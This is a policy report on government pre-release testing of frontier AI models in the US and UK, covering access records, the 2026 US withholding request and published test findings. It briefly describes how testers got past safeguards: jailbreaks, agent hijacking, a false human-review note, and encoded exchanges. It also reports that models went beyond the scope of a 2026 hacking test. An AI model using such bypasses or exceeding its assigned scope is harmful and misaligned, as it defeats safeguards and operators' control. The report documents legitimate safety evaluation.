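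*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not release it. The framework is mainly meant to find out whether a model could carry out cyber-attacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments of frontier models. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to review a draft at a meeting on 4 August. Meta could therefore help shape the framework even though it had no announced CAISI agreement.

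The framework's best-known feature gives the government up to 30 days to examine a model. Reports differ on when this period ends. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* put it before release, while The Straits Times and MeriTalk put it before the developer shares the model with other "trusted partners". Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos to selected partners in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, so a deadline tied to public release might never have applied. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company offering three days would still be within the limit.

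The agreements are between CAISI and individual companies, and they cover joint research and testing before and after release. The framework comes from a presidential order and is open to any developer willing to take part. Its known tests are about hacking, while CAISI also works on biological and chemical risks. Tom's Hardware expected the agreements and any White House review to run in parallel and found it unclear how they would interact. In October CNA reported that the institute, by then renamed CAISSI, "plays a role" in the framework. Most plausibly, CAISSI does at least some of the testing and the White House coordinates it, but officials have not confirmed this.

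It is therefore hard to tell which arrangement a company is using. In September, Altman told Axios that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process had been "productive". CBS News included this in its report on the framework, but OpenAI's agreement with CAISI already provided for testing before release. Public sources also do not show whether a submission under the framework includes OpenAI's own test results or only the model.

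### Later promises and proposed laws

In late September 2026, Trump and several technology companies signed a separate promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies agreed to work with outside auditors. The Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In early December the signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) what role government testing plays if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government can test with classified knowledge that a private auditor lacks, but neither the agreements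 nor the Accord divides the work this way.

Guidance that CAISSI published with two security agencies on 16 October comes closer to the information pledge. It covers "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's controls. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask developers to share information about these incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the National Security Agency (NSA). This request is voluntary, but it fills an obvious gap in the 2024 announcement because a company often knows about such events when no outside tester could.

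In late June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish CAISI in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make it harder for an administration to close CAISI, but would not in itself require any company to submit a model.

A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November goes much further. According to MeriTalk, developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access before first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to provide information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days for its review, which could be extended by another 30. Developers would generally have to implement the agency's recommendations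 before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

The bill would settle by law most of what NIST left open in 2024, including the length of access and the consequences of a bad result. It would also require companies to hand over their own findings before release, as they have already pledged to do under the strong reading of the voluntary pledges, but the findings would go to an intelligence agency rather than to CAISSI. On 18 November, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still described frontier-model legislation as proposals, and the scope and timing of any new laws as uncertain under a divided government.

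## Who gave the UK institute access, and when

The UK institute was testing unreleased models by February 2024, half a year before the US institute announced its first agreements with companies. But the UK institute had no published agreement with any developer, and for most of that year it did not say whose models it had tested. Evidence of its access therefore comes from scattered statements by companies, the institute and ministers, and from newspaper reports based on unnamed sources.

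### Access without a published agreement

No signed agreement from 2024 giving the UK institute access to a company's models appears to be public. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with the institute to test their most advanced models, but they mentioned no contract with any of them. NIST, by contrast, announced that its memoranda existed.

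The UK institute probably had some paperwork with companies too. A company is unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without a confidentiality agreement, and the partnership between the two institutes allowed for "contracts" that limit what they may share. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* reports that Kyle, the technology secretary, told The Times in early 2025 that the government would make the current voluntary agreements mandatory and keep the reporting thresholds unchanged. This is weak evidence that written access agreements existed. Agreements with reporting thresholds sound more definite than spoken assurances, but Kyle may have meant the Seoul commitments, which also use thresholds.

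Kyle's plan had not changed the arrangement by October 2025. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Narayan, the AI minister, still described the testing as a "voluntary collaboration" with developers.

The government also signed memoranda with individual companies, which seem to have been mostly about things other than model access. It signed one with Anthropic in February 2025. *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (McKeon, 2025) described it as the first deal of the government's new sovereign AI unit, and Anthropic's chief executive talked about using its assistant Claude to improve public services. OpenAI's memorandum of July 2025 also dealt largely with adopting AI, but it included sharing technical information with the institute, which is closer to the information pledge than giving access to a model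 is. The AI Security Institute later announced its own memorandum with Google DeepMind, which covers research.

*Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, published by the think tank CEPA in 2026, gives a somewhat different account. It reports that the institute had "in recent months" reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that all four had shared frontier models before release. If CEPA is right, the companies formalised the institute's access about two years after it began. But CEPA may have meant the memoranda, and the one with Anthropic was already a year old by then.

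### The first tests and the companies' complaints

On 5 February 2024, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, announced in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that it had started pre-deployment testing "on models from leading AI companies". He described this as carrying out the Bletchley testing plan, and wrote that nine companies had agreed at Bletchley to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The tests would cover misuse, effects on society, models' ability to act autonomously, and safeguards. The institute had 23 technical researchers at the time.

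Hogarth named neither the companies nor the models. The British technology trade body techUK mentions Anthropic and Google DeepMind in connection with the early testing in its *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) refers to only one completed pre-deployment test, on an unnamed frontier model. When Hogarth used the plural in February, he may therefore have been counting tests that were planned or still under way.

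Google's Gemini Ultra is the obvious candidate for the unnamed model. A short news item, *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, cites a February Financial Times report that the institute had access to unreleased models such as Ultra. Google released Ultra that same week, so the testers may have had it for months or only days. Neither Google nor the institute appears to have confirmed the report.

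The Financial Times report was mainly about the companies' complaints. In the short news item *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*, Gale (2024) recounts that, according to sources familiar with the process, developers wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. Gale names Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta as the companies pressing for answers, and adds that no policy prevented a company from releasing a model that the tests had found risky.

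These were reasonable questions. A company can't fit a test into its release schedule without knowing how long the test takes. The institute's founding paper had established only that the tests were not pass/fail, so a company could still worry that the government would publicise a bad result or press it to delay. The complaints also suggest that some developers were still negotiating terms three months after Bletchley, when British officials were describing the matter as agreed.

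### The dispute of spring 2024

That spring Politico reported that the arrangement was largely failing. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report, only Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it first. Citing four people close to the matter, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without such a test.

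Jack Clark of Anthropic told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister who was then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that companies could not go through burdensome procedures in every jurisdiction, and said that Meta's "principal relationship" was with the US institute.

Clegg's concern about duplication was reasonable, because a company could not easily let every government in the Bletchley testing plan run separate tests before every release. But Meta had not announced a testing agreement with the US institute either. Clark's difficulty seems to have been more practical. In June 2024, a few months after releasing Claude 3, Anthropic announced that it had given the UK institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and that the institute had shared its results with the US institute.

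One online commentator wrote at the time that people at the institute, and at either OpenAI or Anthropic, had privately called Politico's report very wrong and said that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. These people reportedly could not say more because information about unreleased models was secret. This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it is less reliable than Politico's reporting, but it fits with techUK's mention of Anthropic and with the institute's claim in May of "real engagement" from leading companies on pre-deployment testing.

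The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. When Politico spoke to its sources, Anthropic may already have been arranging the test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and few people would have known about it. Politico's report is probably right about Claude 3, since nobody seems to have contradicted it on that point. Its broader claim that Google DeepMind was the only company giving early access is more doubtful.

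The institute declined to say whose models it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. On 28 May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee expressed concern about the reports. It asked the next government to confirm which models the institute had tested before release and which it had been unable to get. It also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's reasons.

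The government has not adopted this as a practice. In January 2026 Narayan answered a parliamentary question about whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such access because of commercial and security sensitivities. Secrecy about an unreleased model makes sense, since its existence may be a trade secret. That reason is much weaker once the model is on sale, and if a company refused access, there would be no test to keep secret.

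### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind had the best reputation for access in spring 2024, but a year later it drew the next public complaint. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing details of its safety testing at the same time. On 29 August, the campaign group PauseAI UK published a letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. They wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent" and called on Google to clarify its commitment.

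TIME magazine then established that the UK institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, as *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* recounts. Google had earlier failed to answer a journalist who asked whether it had shared the model with governments. It now told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute and outside experts. Google said it was keeping its public commitments, including those it made in Seoul.

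Google was right that the Seoul text does not require a company to give the UK a model before release. The parliamentarians had a better case on transparency, because the same text commits companies to explaining how, if at all, governments take part in assessing their risks. Google gave its explanation about five months after the release, when a magazine asked. Its first reply could also have misled readers, since "we shared the model with the institute" is true whether the institute received it before or after the release.

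### The record by model

The institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024, according to Ilott and Leung, and Narayan put the total at over 30 in October 2025. Neither figure separates tests before release from tests afterwards, and both include models that anyone could use. There are only about a dozen models for which the public can tell whether the institute had access before release.

The best evidence is the joint reports that the UK and US institutes published in November and December 2024 on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, information has come out less systematically. CEPA reported that the UK institute tested GPT-5 before OpenAI released it, and the parliamentary question of January 2026 presupposed that Google DeepMind had given early access to Gemini 3.

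Ministers have made exceptions to their rule against commentary. In June 2026 the government told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in writing that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

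| Model | Company | Released | UK access before release | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Google | February 2024 | Yes | Press report (Financial Times), unconfirmed |
| Claude 3 | Anthropic | March 2024 | No | Press report (Politico) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | Yes | Confirmed by the company |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | Anthropic | October 2024 | Yes | Confirmed by the institute |
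| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | Yes | Confirmed by the institute |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 2025 | No, only afterwards | Confirmed by the company |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Yes | Reported by CEPA |
| Gemini 3 | Google | November 2025 | Yes | Stated in a parliamentary question |
| Mythos and Fable | Anthropic | 2026 | Yes | Confirmed by the government |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026, to selected partners | No | Confirmed by the institute |
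| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | Yes | Confirmed by the institute |

Every model in the table comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the companies that Sunak said in June 2023 had promised "early or priority access". CEPA's list of agreements includes Microsoft, but without a named model. There seems to be no public confirmation that Meta or xAI gave the institute early access to any model, although it may have tested some without saying so.

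The table also doesn't show how good the access was. The institute might have had several weeks with one model and a few days with another, and both would count as access before release.

### The US request of September 2026

The institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before its release, for a different reason than with Claude 3. Anthropic launched the model on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only. ITPro, relaying the Financial Times, called this the first time the UK institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, though it was the second if Politico was right about Claude 3. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute.

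An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* describes Politico's sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

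The next morning, the newspaper City AM published *White House tells AI giants to hold models back from UK safety* (Koopman, 2026), which attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The US official said that Washington wanted to make sure American models were secure before companies shared them with allies. Anthropic said that access to Mythos 5.1 was initially limited to US organisations, and that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible".

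Koopman concluded that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request already. That is likely, but the date of the request is not public, so Anthropic may have restricted the model before anyone asked. The restriction also extended beyond Britain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had no access to Mythos 5.1 either, though it had begun testing the earlier Mythos 5 in September after months of talks.

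It is harder to tell how new the US policy was. The official said it had applied to "every new frontier model that comes out". Bloomberg described it as a change, and the UK institute had indeed tested Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before release. Trump's executive order of June 2026 may explain the discrepancy. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the order envisages a voluntary preview for the US government before any other trusted partner. If the US finishes its preview early enough, the UK can still test the model before release, so both descriptions could be partly true.

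### The reported reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. According to the Reuters account in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could again give the UK institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the Telegraph attributed the reversal to lobbying by Narayan.

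Narayan confirmed the outcome in a speech in London the next day. He said the UK had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing together ministers and technology executives. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* also quotes him as saying he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation of models.

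The British side therefore confirmed the reversal, but the terms are still unclear. The US may have dropped its claim to test first, or it may only have agreed to finish in time for the UK to follow. It is also uncertain whether the institute then received Mythos 5.1. The reversal removes an obstacle to sharing but does not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to share anything.

### Access that depends on another government

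In 2024 the UK institute had to persuade companies to give it access to their models. By September 2026 it also needed the consent of the companies' home government, which can change its decision for reasons unrelated to the institute or its tests.

The September request was apparently not legally binding, but Anthropic had strong reasons to comply after its dispute with the Pentagon and the June order restricting two of its models. The UK had much less to bargain with, since no written promise of access came out of either the Bletchley or the Seoul summit.

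The US government's stated reason has some merit. A model that is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software could be used against American systems, and each additional organisation that holds it makes a leak slightly more likely, so it is sensible to fix the most serious weaknesses first. But this is a better argument for a short delay than for denying an ally access until release, particularly as the UK institute had already handled Mythos. It also applies much less to testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, where there is no software for the US to repair first.

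Even a short delay can matter. If the US government used all 30 days that the White House framework allows and the company released the model immediately afterwards, the UK institute could test the model only after its release. Its testers might still find a weakness in the safeguards, but customers would already be using the model.

Observers disagree about how long the institute can keep its position. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called the Mythos 5.1 report "just the start of what is to come". He considered any British AI strategy that relies on the institute for more than two years "unserious". De Zoete told the parliamentary committee that the institute's trusted relationships still let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". The best evidence for his view is that OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra while Anthropic was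 withholding Mythos 5.1. The reversal less than three weeks after Politico's report also gives his view some support. But the UK needed a minister's lobbying to regain access that it had previously arranged directly with the companies.

A British law would solve only part of this problem. When Kyle talked in early 2025 about making access compulsory, he was confident that Trump would not object. Such a law would work against a merely reluctant company, because the UK could keep an untested model off the British market. But if the US government had told the company to withhold the model, the company would have to disobey one government or the other, and most of its staff, data centres and customers may well be in the United States. If it obeyed the US, Britain could block the release at home, but its institute would still not have the model to test.

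## What the tests found and who learned of it

The fullest public evidence of what the institutes learned from early access is a pair of technical reports from late 2024. They describe the two institutes' joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Both companies have long since replaced these models, so the scores don't measure what current models can do. But readers can still use the reports to follow a finding from the institute to the company and on to the public.

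### How the joint tests worked

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two compared methods and results. The testers first ran a practice set of tasks to find and fix faults that might be holding the model back, then ran the full set. In many tasks the model worked as an agent, meaning that it was given a goal and some software tools, proposed an action, received the result and continued until it succeeded or ran out of steps. The hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must find text hidden in a target computer system. For the main hacking scores, the institutes gave the model ten attempts at each task and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, since a real attacker can also keep trying.

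The institutes described the testing time only as a "limited period" before release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an article from UK AISI's first year, describes how long different rounds of testing take. A light, automated round takes a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. A standard round, with some manual work and new attack methods, takes one to two weeks of testing. The most thorough round takes several weeks and can include human uplift studies. The institute planned to move up a level only when the quicker tests showed something concerning. The joint tests involved much manual work, so they probably took weeks rather than days.

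### Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before it released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. They published their report four weeks later, on 19 November (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes compared the model with the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, all of which were already publicly available. A new model that does no better than these probably adds little to what an attacker can already get.

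Anthropic gave the US institute a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't decline harmful requests and isn't offered to the public. The institute used it to grade answers to harmful requests, because an ordinary model might have refused to process them. The UK institute may have had much less access when it tested the June version. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred from Anthropic's model card that the institute's access had been as shallow as possible, since the company would otherwise have mentioned deeper access. The inference is plausible, but it rests on what the model card omits.

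In biology, the US institute used a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The model scored well below human experts on questions about cloning procedures, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about as well as the experts on questions about tables. When given software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about those sequences. The UK institute also tested biology but did not publish its findings. Ilott and Leung explained that month that the institute's results often contain sensitive material.

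Both institutes got past the model's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to do that. The UK institute reused one it had written for the June model, without adapting it. The new model complied with 78% of the harmful requests in a public test set on the first attempt, and with 98% when the testers allowed five attempts. Another attack, aimed at agents, raised the share of harmful multi-step tasks that the model went along with from 13% to 84%. The US institute scored answers from 1 to 5 for how much they would help someone with a harmful request. Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers scored 1, but with each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5.

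The safeguards had improved somewhat. One public attack that had worked within 20 attempts on 53% of requests to the June model now worked on 19%. The UK institute still concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious requests. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models.

### OpenAI's o1, December 2024

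OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their report on 18 December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) again gave the company their initial findings before the release. They tested the same areas as they had for Claude, except safeguards, and added the upgraded Claude to the comparison models.

OpenAI had supplied an early version of o1 that did not have all the safeguards planned for the public version and had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes wrote workarounds and reran the full set of tests, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. The UK institute said it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking capabilities in the limited time it had.

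The clearest new result came from the US institute's 40 public hacking challenges, where o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them did. On the UK institute's challenges, o1 did no better than Claude. The UK testers also reported that o1-preview, o1's forerunner, could warn a user when a hacking technique might set off security alerts and advise on how to avoid triggering them. They thought o1 could probably do the same.

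According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. Other parts of the US government were therefore learning about an unreleased model in 2024, before the 2026 agreements emphasized such involvement.

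The table gives the main scores from both tests, with the best comparison model's score in brackets. The Claude figures come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and the technical report.

| Test (2024) | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
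| Hacking, apprentice level | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

On the UK institute's scale, an apprentice has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. In the machine-learning test, 100% stands for the greatest improvement humans had achieved.

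Small differences between these scores mean little. The upgraded Claude scored 36% on the apprentice-level challenges in the first report and 46% in the second. The first score was based on 14 challenges and the second apparently on 13, so one more success raises the score by seven or eight percentage points. The institutes also cautioned that their findings were preliminary, that they had spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, and that users with more time would probably get better results from the models.

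### What the governments gained from the 2024 tests

The US institute's biology questions and hacking challenges were public, so an outside researcher could have run them on the model soon after its release. Early access gave the governments those results sooner, and perhaps some confidence that the testers had done the work properly.

Other results depended on material that outsiders didn't have. The UK institute had commissioned or written 32 of its 47 hacking challenges privately, and had developed a private set of questions about criminal activity in consultation with the Home Office. One of the four jailbreaks that the US institute used on Claude was the private one that the UK institute had written for the June model, so one government had learned of a specific weakness from the other.

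But the published findings all come from the institutes' own tests, not from results that Anthropic or OpenAI handed over. If the information pledge means sharing risk information that is not public, which is the middle reading, these findings are at best partial evidence that the companies kept it.

There is also no public record of either company changing its model or delaying its release because of these tests. Anthropic learned before the release that an old jailbreak still worked, and may have quietly fixed something or decided that the fix could wait. Waiting would have been defensible, though neither institute argued this. The model's measured capabilities were mostly close to those of models already on sale, so an attacker who got around its safeguards would have gained little that was new.

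The public learned of the institutes' findings last, after customers had been able to use Claude for four weeks and o1 for almost two. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* recorded that the joint test had taken place. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentioned the tests of "a version" of o1 but did not include the results.

### Weaknesses found and fixed in 2025

Both companies documented changes a year later, in accounts published on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two weaknesses that the US institute, by then called CAISI, found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the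 user was logged in.

CAISI's testers at first thought nobody could exploit the weaknesses, because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the weaknesses with an agent hijacking attack, which tricks the AI into following an attacker's instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. The testers reported it to OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

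OpenAI apparently made this fix after releasing ChatGPT Agent. CAISI had early access to the system but mainly used it to understand how it was built, and attacked the product itself after release. Users were therefore exposed for a time, though probably not for long, since OpenAI dated both the release and this work with CAISI to July. The early access still contributed to the serious finding that soon followed, although the test would have looked fruitless on release day.

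The UK institute worked with OpenAI on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May 2025, its testers attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Among other things, they found ways to get harmful content into or out of the product without triggering OpenAI's moderation. In response, OpenAI changed the product, how it enforced its rules, and how it trained its classifiers, the programs that detect harmful content.

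This work started before the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. Some of the fixes must have come early enough to protect users from the first day, but OpenAI did not say when it made each one. It reported the UK institute's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked universally, and they set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

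Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters it uses to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers examined them before the company deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and kept finding weaknesses afterwards. A false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the content got past the early filters, and Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also disguised harmful exchanges in a code that the filters could not recognise, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

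Anthropic also did not say which of these cases it fixed before release and which after. At least one fix was unfinished in September, when the company was still using a jailbreak from the testers' new automated attack system to improve its safeguards.

These accounts are much better evidence of practical benefit than the 2024 reports, but they come from the companies, which chose the examples and had good reason to pick ones that ended well. A short statement from the US institute on 25 September, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), directed readers to the two companies' posts and gave no results of its own, so the public learned about these tests from the companies being tested and not, as in 2024, from the institutes. The statement did attribute the "concrete security improvements" in the posts to CAISI's research and evaluations, which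 confirmed the companies' accounts in outline.

### Information that came from the companies

Both companies also said they gave the testers internal information that they could not have obtained by querying a model. According to Anthropic, the government testers received details of how its safeguards worked, "documented vulnerabilities", safeguards reports and detailed rules on which requests the company prohibits. They could also see the scores that the classifiers gave each exchange, and so could judge how close an attack had come to succeeding.

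The documented vulnerabilities are the closest thing in these accounts to what the companies had pledged to share. Anthropic already knew about these weaknesses and disclosed them to testers, including its home government's. It presented this as a practical way to save the testers from "searching blindly", but the information pledge doesn't depend on a company's motive. On the middle reading, Anthropic seems to have kept the promise for its safeguards. Where it shared the information before a release, it may also have met the strong reading for those weaknesses. Its list doesn't include results of its own capability tests or cases of misuse by customers, so it covers only part of the risk information a company holds.

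OpenAI described its work with the UK institute in similar detail. It provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and internal guidance on biological misuse, and let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitor for harmful content. It also switched off the system that would normally have banned the testers' accounts. OpenAI mentioned giving CAISI, its home government's institute, early access to ChatGPT Agent, but did not mention any comparable internal material. CAISI may have received such material too, but the public evidence suggests that most of the internal information OpenAI shared went to a trusted foreign institute.

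### Two UK evaluations from 2026

By April 2026 the UK institute could publish much faster. The New York Times reported that the institute's findings on Anthropic's Mythos came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, and that the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access. Most outside experts had no access, so they could not test Anthropic's claims about the model's hacking abilities. Security experts cited the institute's findings widely, which suggests they valued a second opinion from someone who had used the model.

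The tests had become harder too. In 2024, most of the UK institute's hacking challenges were at the two lowest levels of difficulty, and o1 failed every task at apprentice level or above that involved planning and carrying out attacks. In the spring of 2026, the institute was using a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack would usually take a skilled human about 20 hours, but the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster. This test comes closer to measuring whether a model could carry out a real operation, although the simulated network has no security team fighting back, as a real company might.

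A second case began as a routine hacking evaluation on 25 July 2026. On 3 August the UK institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another laboratory had sometimes gone beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI later made this public and said the evaluation had taken place in controlled environments that imitate real networks. It also said it would bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories to discuss how to run high-risk evaluations safely.

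Unlike the findings published in 2024, which were about what a model could do when a tester asked, this one was about something the models did outside their assignment. The institute informed OpenAI within nine days of the start of the evaluation, and some of that time may have passed before anything went wrong. As usual, the institute reported the finding to the company, which then told the public.

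### Who received each finding

| Finding | Institute | Company | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old jailbreaks work on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US and UK | Before release | Four weeks after release, from the institutes |
| o1 solves three more cryptography challenges | US | Before release | 13 days after release, from the institutes |
| UK biology results for both models | UK | Probably before release | Withheld from the joint reports |
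| Attackers could take over a ChatGPT Agent session | US | Immediately, apparently after release | September 2025, from OpenAI |
| A false note about human review gets past Anthropic's filters | US, UK or both | During testing, date unknown | September 2025, from Anthropic |
| UK findings on Mythos | UK | Date unknown | Six days after the announcement, from the institute |
| Models go beyond the scope of a hacking test | UK | 3 August 2026 | Afterwards, from OpenAI |

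A confidential test can satisfy a company's pledge to inform governments, provided the company shares what it knows as well as the model. Paragraph VII of the Seoul text covers details that a company doesn't publish, so the last column has no bearing on whether a company kept its promise. If Anthropic gives CAISI a list of known weaknesses for a test, the US government has that information even if neither side mentions it publicly. Publishing the list could do harm if the weaknesses hadn't been fixed.

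The UK biology results show why outsiders can't check this. The two joint reports reveal that the results exist, but not whether they were reassuring, how fully the institute discussed them with the companies, or whether the companies contributed results of their own. The companies' later accounts help, but a company could truthfully write that it had shared "documented vulnerabilities" even if it had left out the worst ones.

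An institute could confirm some of this without revealing anything dangerous. For example, NIST could have said in its September 2025 statement whether CAISI had received the companies' own test results before release. Readers would then have known which kinds of risk information had reached the US government, while the details stayed confidential.

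## What a government cannot learn from testing a model

A government can learn about a model's risks by testing the model or by receiving information the company already has, such as the results of the company's own tests or a record of how customers misused the model last month. Model access allows only testing, in which the government produces its own findings by choosing the tasks, running them and recording what happens.

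British ministers have also described the testing as information-sharing. In a written answer of 27 March 2026, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, Narayan said the UK institute's close work with developers "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks". He also mentioned the many weaknesses that the institute had found in models and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed before release. This work is useful, but it mostly consists of the government informing the companies. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, by Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, distinguishes testing from information-sharing. It surveys what companies must disclose or have promised to disclose, and treats government testing as an additional way for countries to learn about capabilities.

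### What testers can find and what they miss

| Risk information | What a tester can learn from the model | What the company may know |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Whether the model can do the tasks set, in the time allowed | Results of its own tests, including those on earlier versions |
| Training | Very little | The data, the methods and any problems along the way |
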